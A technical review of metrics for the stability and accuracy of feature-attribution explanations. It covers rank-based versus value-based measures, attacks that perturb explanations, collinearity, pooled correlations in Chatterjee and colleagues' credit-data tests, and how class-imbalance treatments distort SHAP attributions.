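Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this fragility to the high dimensionality and nonlinearity of neural networks. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient explanation never changes. They then analyze a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function and find that a small change to the input scales every attribution by the same factor, as in logistic regression. This scaling affects neither Spearman's correlation nor their scores, which they divide by the total. The simple model therefore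 cannot explain the reordering in their experiments, which must depend on the more complicated behavior of deep networks.

They also caution that an unstable explanation is not necessarily wrong. A gradient describes the model at one input. If the model behaves differently at a nearby input, both explanations can be correct, and the instability comes from the model.

### Cosine similarity and Kendall's tau

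Researchers training a model to have stable rankings cannot optimize Kendall's tau directly, because it jumps when two features swap and is flat otherwise. Many use a distance instead. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* shows three altered explanations of one image that are equally far from the original but have very different values of tau. The paper recommends cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of attributions and ignores their overall size.

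Its main theorem compares two explanations, *X* and *X′*, with a third, *Y*. The scores in *X* and *X′* cannot be negative, and those in *Y* are random and positive. The theorem also requires a series of steps that leads from *X* to *X′*. Each step either swaps two scores or shrinks one score, and no step may increase the cosine similarity with *Y*. Under these conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$$

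where the average is over all *Y* that meet the cosine condition. An explanation at a smaller angle to *Y* therefore has at least as high a tau on average.

The theorem does not cover signed attributions or guarantee anything about a single pair of explanations. The two explanations in the near-tie example have a cosine similarity of 0.99999 and a tau of 0. If the first explanation's scores were cubed, the result would have a cosine similarity of only 0.95 with the original, but a tau of 1.

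The paper also adds a cosine term to existing training methods, including TRADES, which protects a model's predictions against altered inputs. It then attacks the resulting models with noise designed to change their explanations. The table shows Kendall's tau between the explanations before and after the attack, including results for a model trained with Pearson correlation instead of cosine similarity.

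| Training | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| TRADES with Pearson correlation | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TRADES with cosine similarity | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The cosine term raised tau in eight of nine cases across three training methods and three datasets, but the gains on CIFAR-10 were at most 0.02. A value-based measure can therefore help stabilize a ranking, though the benefit varies greatly between datasets.

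### Protecting the top features

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, argue that distance is the wrong target because users usually see only the top few features. They illustrate this with an original explanation and two altered ones:

| Feature | Original | Altered, first | Altered, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
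| Education | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Spouse | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Distance from original** | | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| **Top-three overlap** | | 100% | 67% |
| **Spearman's correlation** | | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The second altered explanation drops income from the top three, yet it is slightly closer to the original than the first. The difference is so small that distance barely distinguishes the two cases. Top-three overlap, however, ignores the swap of savings and income in the first altered explanation.

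Their experiments compare an attack that tries to push features out of the top *k* with one that tries to maximize distance. For models with no special defense, the share of top features that survived was:

| Dataset | Rank-based attack | Distance-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Bank (marketing) | 83.0% | 94.0% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 64.0% |
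| ADHD (graphs) | 45.5% | 81.1% |

On COMPAS, a test based on the distance attack would suggest that the top features were almost perfectly stable. Even 84.2% suggests less stability than it appears to, because the experiment uses the top eight of 16 features, and a random ranking would keep half of them on average. On retina scans, however, where the explanations ranked neurons inside the network instead of pixels, the distance attack displaced more of the top 50 neurons than the rank-based attack did for eight of the nine models tested.

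Chen and colleagues propose ranking thickness, the average gap between the scores of a top-*k* feature and a lower-ranked one along the paths from the input to nearby inputs. For one model trained on COMPAS, they counted the steps an attack needed before a top feature first fell below a lower-ranked one. This count correlated at 0.89 with thickness but only 0.06 with how quickly the attributions change as the input changes. Sensitivity measures that rate, so it would have predicted almost nothing about the stability of the top features in this case. Thickness predicted it well because it uses the gaps between scores, which a rank-based metric discards.

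Their training method, R2ET, rewards wide gaps between top and lower features and penalizes attributions that change quickly. Testing these parts separately gave mixed results under the rank-based attack:

| Training | Bank | MNIST | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 83.0% | 59.0% | 45.5% |
| Slower change only | 78.4% | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| Wider gaps only | 100.0% | 82.8% | 60.7% |
| Both | 80.4% | 85.7% | 71.6% |

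On the Bank dataset, slowing the change in attributions made the top features less stable, while widening the gaps between attributions kept those features completely stable. On MNIST, either method alone achieved nearly all of the improvement.

### Small shifts in images

Rank-based measures can also exaggerate instability. If an explanation of a photograph shifts by one pixel, it still highlights the same object, but many of its top pixels may change. Ghorbani and colleagues noticed that random noise lowered the top-1,000 overlap to under 30% but hardly changed the overall shape of their explanations.

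Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that under the usual measures random noise could look as damaging as a deliberate attack. They proposed counting a top pixel as preserved if it lies close to a top pixel of the other explanation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack was near 40%, but more than 90% of the original top pixels had a new top pixel within one pixel, counting diagonals.

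Part of this increase is due to chance. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the test uses the top 100. If both sets of 100 were scattered at random, the ordinary overlap would average 13%, but about 69% of the pixels in one set would lie within one pixel of the other. Real explanations are not scattered at random, so these baselines are approximate, but 90% is less impressive when chance alone would give about 69%. On a larger photograph of a flower, where chance matters less, the ordinary overlap was 14% and the more lenient version was 37%.

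Kamath and colleagues adapt Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau by averaging each pixel's attribution with its neighbors' before ranking. The resulting metrics are no longer strictly rank-based. For instance, attributions of 0.9, 0 and 0 have a lower average than three attributions of 0.4, but cubing all the scores, which preserves their order, reverses this. The adaptation also requires features to have meaningful neighbors, which the features in a table of applicants do not.

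### Thresholds for text

For text, an attack on an explanation typically replaces words while trying to preserve the meaning and the prediction. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) points out that attacks on predictions have a clear success criterion, while earlier attacks on explanations ran until they exhausted the search or reached a limit on changes. To judge whether an attack on an explanation succeeded, researchers have to choose a similarity measure and a threshold. That paper and *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) study this choice for local surrogate methods such as LIME, including how the measures differ in their sensitivity to changes.

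The film review from Jukić and colleagues, in which two explanations agree on the top word but reverse the other six, shows how much the choice can matter. With a threshold of 0.5, the conclusions would be:

| Measure | Similarity | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | Stable |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.73 | Stable |
| Top-three overlap | 0.33 | Unstable |
| Spearman's correlation | −0.25 | Unstable |
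| Kendall's tau | −0.43 | Unstable |

Rank-biased overlap measures how many features two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with smaller weights for longer lists. Here each weight is half the one before. Like Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, it uses only order, but it leads to the opposite conclusion because most of its weight is on the top of the ranking. Some disagreements between stability metrics therefore come from how they weight positions, not from whether they use values or ranks.

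### Retrained models and collinear features

Sensitivity and the rank-based metric both keep the model fixed. A third kind of stability concerns what happens when someone trains the model again with a different random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define the three properties as follows:

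- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof also requires that, for any two collinear features, some retrained models give the first a higher attribution and others give the second a higher one. For example, if income and the debt-to-income ratio are collinear, a complete ranking must rank one above the other. Suppose it ranks income higher. A stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model gives the debt-to-income ratio a higher attribution, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

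Allowing ties avoids the conflict by giving up completeness. A ranking that ties income and the debt ratio doesn't contradict either kind of model, but it is unfaithful to both under the definition above, because each model puts one feature first. The paper later uses a weaker definition, which measures unfaithfulness as the probability that a ranking puts two features in the opposite order to the model. By that measure, a tie is never wrong, while any fixed order of two interchangeable features is wrong for half of the models.

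A tie loses information about the order of the tied features, which for five features could have been any of 120. But if the features are interchangeable, their order in one model cannot be used to predict their order in the next.

Caraker and colleagues find the ties by averaging the attributions of several retrained models and testing whether the difference between two features is large compared with how much it varies from model to model. If it is not, they treat the features as tied. Deciding which ranks to trust therefore requires the attribution values.

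On synthetic data with correlated features, retraining reversed the order of 16% to 19% of collinear feature pairs. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3% and 4%. Another method, which leaves two features unordered when their confidence intervals overlap, had reversal rates of 0.2% to 3.1% but ordered only about 22 of 40 pairs. Averaging sometimes requires more models. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of two tumor cell measurements, perimeter and area, still reversed 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped reversing only with 50.

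In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. The theorem does not cover the size of the changes in attribution, which depends on the type of model. In boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 should in theory get 5.26 times the importance of the other, but the ratio was 1.30 in an experiment with trees three levels deep. In a random forest, which builds its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

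Suppose two collinear features have a combined importance of 0.40, three others have much less, and retraining swaps the first two:

| Ratio of the two attributions | Attributions | Distance after the swap | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.26 | 0.336 and 0.064 | 0.385 | 0.9 |
| 1.30 | 0.226 and 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.9 |
| 1.01 | 0.201 and 0.199 | 0.003 | 0.9 |

Spearman's correlation is the same in every row, while the distance varies by a factor of more than 100. For a large random forest, the swap would be negligible under a value-based metric.

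A rule that ties nearly equal scores would also remove the last swap from the ranking. The tolerance inferred for the xai-agg library would tie the last three features in the four-feature example, raising Spearman's correlation from 0.2 to 1. The credit tests of Chatterjee and colleagues used random forests, in which collinear features tend to have similar attributions. Without a rule for ties, noise in the explainer alone could reorder those features while barely changing their attributions.

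## Three rank-based metrics tested on credit data

Chatterjee and colleagues presented their rank-based metrics at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, together with a direct test of whether these metrics behave like the value-based ones. The test used three credit datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Categorical features | Numerical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 13 | 7 |
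| Taiwan | 30,000 | 8 | 16 |
| PAKDD2010 | 39,988 | 15 | 13 |

They removed records with missing values, turned each categorical feature with few categories into a set of 0-or-1 features, and numbered the categories of features that had many. They then trained a random forest on 80% of each dataset, picked 100 random applicants per dataset, and explained each prediction with LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which produced 300 explanations per dataset. They scored every explanation with the rank-based and value-based versions of the three metrics and computed Spearman's correlation between the two versions over the 300 explanations.

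| Quality | German | Taiwan | PAKDD2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Stability against sensitivity | −0.70 | −0.86 | −0.60 |

The correlations in the last row are negative because low sensitivity means high stability. Perfect agreement would be −1, so −0.86 is the strongest agreement in the table.

Chatterjee and colleagues set out to show that the rank-based metrics capture the same concepts as the established ones, and they interpret the results as support for this. They describe the correlations as high or strong, except those for complexity and stability on PAKDD2010, which they call low to medium. They use the rank-based metrics in all their later experiments.

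### Choosing between two explanations

A correlation of 0.56 is easier to interpret as a share of pairs. Suppose someone picks two of the 300 explanations at random and asks which is simpler. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the two metrics give the same answer is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

where ρ is Spearman's correlation. For 0.56 this is 70%, so the metrics disagree on three pairs in ten, compared with five in ten for unrelated metrics. Even the strongest correlation in the table, −0.86, implies disagreement on about one pair in six.

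Most of the pairs of explanations that the metrics rank in opposite orders have similar scores. At a correlation of 0.56, the metrics rank about 40% of pairs in opposite orders when the value-based scores are half a standard deviation apart, and about 16% when they are two standard deviations apart. NRC could therefore identify very simple explanations on PAKDD2010 fairly well, but it would be unreliable for detecting small differences in complexity.

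In practice, people usually choose between explanations of the same applicant. The merging method of Chatterjee and colleagues, for example, weights LIME, SHAP and Anchor separately for each prediction. The 300 explanations form 44,850 pairs, but only 300 pairs (0.7%) contain two explanations of the same applicant. The two metrics could disagree on all of these same-applicant pairs with almost no effect on the correlation.

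### Confidence intervals

Chatterjee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a formula that also suits Spearman's correlation:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1+r^2/2}{n-3}}\right)$$

With *n* = 300, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.56 is 0.47 to 0.64. But the formula for this interval assumes independent observations, and the 300 explanations describe only 100 applicants. An applicant whose prediction is hard to explain may get unusual scores with all three explainers.

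Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure each patient several times. *Feasibility of Gamified EEG Neurofeedback Combined with Adaptive Working-Memory Training* (2026) had three observations from each of 20 participants. It computed confidence intervals by resampling participants instead of observations, because treating the 60 observations as independent would have inflated the effective sample size. The equivalent here would be to draw 100 applicants at random with replacement, keep all three explanations of each, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times.

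That calculation requires the individual scores, which the paper does not include. A cautious approximation sets *n* to 100, treating each applicant's three explanations as one observation. The last row omits the minus signs.

| Quality | German | Taiwan | PAKDD2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.62 to 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.59 to 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
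| Stability against sensitivity | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.44 to 0.72 |

All nine intervals are well above zero, so chance cannot explain the agreement. The intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of applicants. Training another forest or rerunning LIME and Anchor, which sample at random, would add more.

### Pooling three explainers

A more serious problem is that each correlation pools explanations from three explainers. If the explainers typically get different scores, two metrics can have a high pooled correlation even if they are unrelated within each explainer.

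Suppose that on both metrics SHAP's 100 explanations take ranks 1 to 100, LIME's take 101 to 200 and Anchor's take 201 to 300. Within each block of 100, the two metrics order the explanations independently. The three blocks have average ranks of 50.5, 150.5 and 250.5, and the overall average is 150.5. The covariance between the two sets of ranks then comes entirely from the block averages:

$$\frac{(-100)^2+0^2+100^2}{3}\approx 6667$$

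The variance of the ranks 1 to 300 is (300² − 1)/12, or about 7,500. Spearman's correlation is the covariance divided by this variance:

$$\rho=\frac{6667}{7500}=\frac{8}{9}\approx 0.89$$

This is higher than any of the nine correlations that Chatterjee and colleagues measured.

Now suppose that Anchor takes ranks 201 to 300 on both metrics, while LIME and SHAP are mixed together over ranks 1 to 200. LIME and SHAP each have an average rank of 100.5, and Anchor has an average rank of 250.5. The covariance is (50² + 50² + 100²)/3 = 5,000, and the correlation is 5,000/7,500, or 2/3.

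Agreement within the blocks matters little in the first case because it accounts for only one-ninth of the variance. The next table shows the pooled correlation under different assumptions about the order within each block. When LIME and SHAP are mixed, their 200 explanations count as one block.

| Position of the explainers | Unrelated within blocks | Reversed within blocks | Identical within blocks |
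|---|---|---|---|
| All three apart, same order on both metrics | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three apart, two neighbors swapped on one metric | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| One apart, the other two mixed | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| All three mixed | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A pooled correlation of 0.78 could therefore come from two metrics that completely disagree about the explanations within every explainer. In the second row, a correlation of 0.56 comes from metrics that agree perfectly within each explainer but order two of the explainers differently. The same reasoning applies to stability against sensitivity, with the signs reversed.

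Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, demonstrates the effect with simulated data. Two groups of 100 observations have different averages and correlations of only 0.08 and 0.01 within each group, but the correlation over all 200 is 0.76. Saccenti also shows that Spearman's correlation is robust to one or two outliers but not to a large group of them. Anchor supplies a third of the explanations here, so using ranks offers little protection against the effect.

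A single unusual system can have a similar effect on metrics for machine translation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined how well automatic metrics match human judgements of translation systems. When the English–German data included one extreme outlier, every metric's correlation with the human scores was above 0.97. Without the outliers, the result depended more on which systems were chosen, and some metrics usually did much better than others.

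#### Do the explainers stand apart?

In later experiments, Chatterjee and colleagues ranked LIME, SHAP, Anchor and the merged explanation from 1 (best) to 4 on each rank-based metric, for ten applicants per dataset. They did this with two methods of weighting the explainers, TOPSIS and EDAS. The table shows the lowest and highest average ranks across the three credit datasets and both methods.

| Explanation | NRC | Stability | Faithfulness |
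|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2.9 to 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| LIME | 3.2 to 3.8 | 2.1 to 2.9 | 1.9 to 3.4 |
| Anchor | 1.4 to 2.0 | 3.9 to 4.0 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| Merged | 1.4 to 1.8 | 2.0 to 2.9 | 2.1 to 3.1 |

SHAP ranked first on stability for every applicant, and Anchor ranked last for at least nine of the ten each time. These ranks compare methods within one applicant, so they don't prove that the methods' scores would not overlap when pooled over many applicants, but the scores in xai-agg's *usage example* suggest that they wouldn't. In three runs on the German data, stability was 0.95 to 1.00 for SHAP, 0.84 to 0.86 for LIME and 0.57 to 0.67 for Anchor.

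The explainers may also differ on value-based metrics. Sensitivity depends on the scale of the attributions, which varies greatly between explainers. For one applicant in the usage example, the largest attribution is 0.81 for Anchor, 0.06 for LIME and 0.05 for SHAP. Treated as a vector, Anchor's explanation is about 12 times as long as either of the others. If every attribution changed by 10%, the distance between the original and changed explanations would be 0.12 for Anchor and 0.01 for both LIME and SHAP.

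Anchor would then have the highest sensitivity because of its scale, and the lowest rank-based stability because its rules change when the data change. That alone would produce a correlation of about −2/3, close to the −0.70 for the German data and stronger than the −0.60 for PAKDD2010. The paper does not give its formula for sensitivity or state whether it rescaled the attributions first, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

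Anchor's explanations also tend to be less complex. Its rule for the same applicant has six conditions, which limits the entropy of the explanation to ln 6, or 1.79. The actual entropy is 1.71, compared with 2.52 for SHAP and 2.63 for LIME. Anchor usually has a low NRC too, based on the average ranks.

Within Anchor, however, the two complexity metrics may disagree. With dense ranks and 29 features, NRC falls as a rule grows from one condition to five, whereas entropy normally rises. This would barely affect the pooled test. If Anchor's scores are separate from those of the other two explainers, whose scores overlap, the order of Anchor's explanations accounts for only 1/27 of the variance, so even a complete reversal would lower the pooled correlation by just 0.07.

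For faithfulness, by contrast, no explainer was consistently first or last, and some of the average ranks were unstable. On PAKDD2010, for instance, Anchor's average rank was 3.0 in the TOPSIS experiment and 2.2 in the EDAS experiment. Differences between explainers are therefore unlikely to account for much of the 0.72 to 0.80, so faithfulness is the best supported of the three results. Differences between applicants could still inflate it, because both versions compare an explanation with the same list of changes in the model's output, and some applicants' changes may be hard for any explainer to match.

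#### Correlations that would separate the effects

Chatterjee and colleagues do not report correlations within each explainer. Splitting the 300 pairs of scores for each dataset and metric by explainer would give three correlations, each over 100 applicants, without requiring new explanations. High correlations would show that the two versions of a metric agree on which applicants received simpler, more faithful or more stable explanations.

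Research on text generation makes a related distinction. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) compares automatic scores with human scores at two levels:

$$r_{\text{sample}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i,Y_i)\qquad r_{\text{system}}=C(\bar X,\bar Y)$$

Here *X<sub>i</sub>* and *Y<sub>i</sub>* are the two sets of scores for the systems' outputs on sample *i*, *C* is a correlation, and the bars mark each system's average over all samples. In the credit test, the samples are applicants and the systems are explainers.

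The sample-level correlation would show whether the two metrics rank the same explainers higher for a given applicant, which is what the merging method needs. With three explainers and no ties, Spearman's correlation for one applicant can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, but the average over 100 applicants would still be informative. The system-level correlation would be computed from only three points, so it could show at most that the metrics rank the explainers alike.

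Neither level replaces the correlations within explainers. If SHAP is always more stable and less sensitive than Anchor, the metrics could have a high sample-level correlation even if they rank the stability of SHAP's own explanations differently. Averaging the three scores for each applicant would not help either, because it would mix the explainers before the comparison.

### The PAKDD2010 exception

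Rank-based complexity and stability correlate least with their value-based versions on PAKDD2010, while faithfulness correlates most there. With the cautious sample size of 100, the gap in complexity between PAKDD2010 and Taiwan (0.56 against 0.78) is unlikely to be due to chance, and the gap with the German data is borderline. For stability, the gap between PAKDD2010 and the German data (0.60 against 0.70) could easily be due to chance, but Taiwan's 0.86 stands out. The faithfulness correlation of 0.80 on PAKDD2010 is practically the same as the 0.79 on the German data.

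One possible cause is the number of features after encoding. PAKDD2010 has 28 original features, more than half of them categorical, while the German data has 20 and the Taiwan data has 24. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) used 185 features for PAKDD2010, 61 for the German data and 76 for the Taiwan data. Chatterjee and colleagues don't give their total for PAKDD2010, but it must have been lower if they numbered the categories of some features that the other study split up.

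Splitting a categorical feature creates many features with attributions close to zero. These near-ties disturb rank-based stability and NRC much more than faithfulness, whose reciprocal ranks give most of the weight to the top few features. This could explain why two correlations fell on PAKDD2010 and the third did not. The other two datasets fit this explanation less well, since Taiwan has slightly more features than the German data but higher correlations for complexity and stability.

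Another possible explanation is that the features are weak predictors. If no feature has much effect on the forest's output, the attributions are small and similar, and their order is mostly noise. This is plausible because the data-mining conference PAKDD (2010) ran the competition to study credit models built on data biased by the earlier decisions of a good scoring system. If that system had already rejected the applicants who looked riskiest, the features it relied on would predict less among those who remained.

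Chatterjee and colleagues do not report the accuracy of their forests, so readers cannot compare it across datasets. In the usage example, a forest for the German data was right 77% of the time, while calling every applicant a good risk would be right about 70% of the time. Predictors can therefore be fairly weak without bringing the correlations down to the PAKDD2010 level.

Pooling the three explainers' scores could also produce the exception on PAKDD2010. The correlation would fall if the scores overlapped more on that dataset or if the two metrics ordered the explainers differently. The rank-based scores don't appear to overlap more, since Anchor's average ranks for NRC and stability are close to those on the other datasets. Any such difference would have to come from the value-based scores, which the paper doesn't show.

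Chatterjee and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. Merging rare categories, dropping features with negligible attributions, or training a deliberately weak forest on the German data would each test one of them.

### One type of model

All nine correlations come from random forests, which Chatterjee and colleagues chose as a good example of a complex model. They stress that their method works with any predictor. The metrics can be computed for any model, but the test provides no evidence that the rank-based and value-based versions would agree for a neural network, boosted trees or logistic regression.

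The type of model also affects the explainers. By default, xai-agg uses a version of SHAP designed for trees, which calculates attributions from the trees' structure instead of estimating them from random samples. For other models, the library offers Kernel SHAP, whose sampling adds noise. SHAP's perfect stability scores may therefore depend partly on the use of random forests. With another model, SHAP's scores might overlap with LIME's, and the pooled correlation would change even if the metrics agreed just as well within each explainer.

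The test also covers only credit data. Chatterjee and colleagues evaluated merged explanations on two health datasets, one on breast cancer and one on student depression, but did not compare the two versions of the metrics on either one.

### Weighted sums and Condorcet votes

When Chatterjee and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with Condorcet votes, the merged explanation's average NRC rank on the German data worsened from 1.4 to 4.0, the worst possible rank. The next table gives its average ranks for all five datasets and three metrics, with the weighted sum first and Condorcet second. Each comparison covers five inputs per dataset.

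| Dataset | NRC | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.4 → 4.0 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 2.4 → 2.6 |
| Taiwan | 1.6 → 3.8 | 2.8 → 3.0 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| PAKDD2010 | 1.6 → 4.0 | 2.25 → 2.4 | 2.0 → 3.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.0 → 4.0 | 3.0 → 2.8 | 1.8 → 1.2 |
| Student depression | 1.8 → 4.0 | 3.2 → 3.0 | 2.6 → 2.4 |
| **Average** | 1.48 → 3.96 | 2.65 → 2.64 | 2.32 → 2.44 |

Nearly all of the weighted sum's advantage over Condorcet was in NRC. Averaged over the five datasets, the two methods were equally stable and almost equally faithful, and Condorcet was more faithful on both health datasets.

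Only ties can change NRC within a dataset, so the Condorcet rankings must have had fewer ties or ties in different places. The reason is less certain, but it may lie in the design of the two methods.

In *Condorcet Fusion for Improved Retrieval*, Montague and Aslam (2002) developed the Condorcet method to merge results from several search engines. It compares items in pairs, and the item that more engines rank higher wins the pair. These pairwise wins can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Montague and Aslam regard the items in a cycle as tied, but their algorithm breaks these ties arbitrarily to give every item its own place in the final list.

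The explainers are the voters, so a feature's position depends on which explainers rank it above other features. In the usage example, the weights are 0.59 for Anchor, 0.53 for LIME and 0.44 for SHAP, so any two explainers can outvote the third. Anchor's rule leaves out 23 of the 29 features, which ties them in Anchor's ranking, but the vote can still put them in a strict order. When LIME and SHAP disagree about two of these features, the vote follows LIME because its weight is larger.

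The weighted sum, by contrast, gives nearly equal scores to features far down the list, and many of these scores would count as ties under the library's inferred tolerance. A Condorcet ranking of 29 features without ties would have an NRC of 69.8, while LIME and SHAP had values between 42.5 and 46.2 in the usage example. The Condorcet ranking would therefore come last on NRC against explanations like these, whichever features it put at the top.

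## Comparisons with known attributions: errors of order and errors of size

The credit tests had no correct attributions to compare explanations with, so they could show that two metrics agreed but not that either was right. Some studies have a reference attribution for every feature, because the researchers either wrote the rule that generated the data or estimated the attributions with far more computation than an explainer normally uses. These studies can score errors of order and errors of size separately.

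The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between an explanation's attributions and the reference attributions. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance used in sensitivity. Spearman's footrule is the L1 distance computed on ranks, so it is the total number of places by which features differ from their reference ranks. The next table shows the scores of two faulty explanations, using the absolute SHAP values in the loan example as the reference.

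| Explanation | Footrule | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributions doubled | 0 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Scores of income and late payments exchanged | 2 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The first explanation is better by the footrule and worse by both distances.

### Treatments for class imbalance

Classes are imbalanced when one outcome, such as fraud or default, is much rarer than the other. A model trained on such data may rarely predict the rare outcome, so practitioners often rebalance the training. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compares the standard treatments:

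- Random undersampling discards records of the common class.
- Random oversampling repeats records of the rare class.
- SMOTE creates new rare-class records by interpolating between existing ones that are close together.
- Class weights leave the data alone but make errors on the rare class count for more.

Kara (2026), in *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, compared six treatments for class imbalance by the errors in SHAP attributions, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats an experiment on many random samples. Kara ranked the treatments by each of eleven measures and computed Kendall's tau between every two rankings. Tau was at least 0.47 between any two rank-based measures, but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 between rank-based measures and the L1 and L2 distances.

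Six treatments form 15 pairs, so each value of tau corresponds to a whole number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The eleven measures produced only six different rankings of the treatments. L1 and L2 produced the same ranking, and the table shows how far the others were from it.

| Measures with the same ranking of treatments | Pairs ordered differently from L1 and L2 | Kendall's tau with L1 and L2 |
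|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap of the top 7 and top 10, recall of the top 7 | 5 of 15 | 0.33 |
| Kendall's tau | 6 of 15 | 0.20 |
| Spearman's correlation, rank-biased overlap | 7 of 15 | 0.07 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top 5 | 8 of 15 | −0.07 |
| Recall of the top 5, cosine similarity | 9 of 15 | −0.20 |

Jaccard overlap divides the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Recall is usually the share of the truly important features that an explanation recovers.

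Each row of the table differs from the next by a single pair of treatments, and the differences add up exactly from top to bottom, so all eleven measures agree on six of the 15 pairs. L1 and L2 disagree with all nine other measures on five pairs. On the remaining four pairs, those nine measures disagree with one another.

Kara describes the agreement among rank-based measures as close, but a tau of 0.47 means that two of them order four of the 15 pairs differently. Two random rankings of six items would agree at least that well 14% of the time. They would also have a tau of −0.20 or lower 36% of the time, so the negative values are no evidence that size errors and order errors are negatively related.

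These coefficients also do not show which treatment ranks first under each kind of measure. Two rankings of six treatments can put the same treatment first and still have a tau as low as −0.33.

Cosine similarity is the most informative entry in the table. It uses the attribution values, yet it ranks the treatments exactly as top-5 recall does and is as far from L1 and L2 as any measure. Unlike the two distances, it ignores overall scale. For the L2 distance, this difference can be written exactly:

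$$\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2=\lVert a^*\rVert^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta)+\bigl(\lVert a\rVert-\lVert a^*\rVert\cos\theta\bigr)^2$$

Here *a* is the explanation, *a*\* is the reference, and cos θ is their cosine similarity. The first term is the error that would remain after multiplying the explanation by the best factor. The second is the error in overall scale. Since cosine similarity and L2 disagree on nine of the 15 pairs, the second term probably accounts for most of the split in Kara's results.

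### How balancing changes the scale

Balancing the classes can produce exactly this kind of error. If the rare class makes up a share π of the population, an ideal model trained on equal numbers of both classes gives shifted odds:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where *p* is the correct probability and *p′* is the balanced model's. The shift is the same for every applicant, so it does not depend on any feature.

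Suppose that 1% of applicants default, and that a typical applicant has a 1% risk. For one applicant, three features raise the log-odds of default by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. With the typical applicant as the baseline, the SHAP values are:

| Feature | Log-odds, either model | Probability, original model | Probability, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.205 |
| Loan amount | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.101 |
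| Account age | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.040 |

On the probability scale, balancing makes every attribution about eight times as large. The order stays the same and the cosine similarity is 0.999, but the L1 distance is 0.30, seven times the total of the original attributions. Error in scale accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared L2 distance.

On the log-odds scale the attributions do not change, because the shift changes only the baseline. Whether a treatment distorts attribution sizes therefore depends partly on which output SHAP explains. If Kara's split came from attributions on the log-odds scale, it would need a different cause, such as treatments that make a model overconfident.

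#### Evidence from trained models

Real treatments shift probabilities by very different amounts. Liu measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies for random forests and boosted trees on five datasets. The gap was 0.052 without treatment, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling.

In theory, class weights should shift the odds as much as undersampling does. One likely reason they did not is that the trees in Liu's forests grow until each leaf contains a single class, so weighting the records hardly changes the leaves' predictions.

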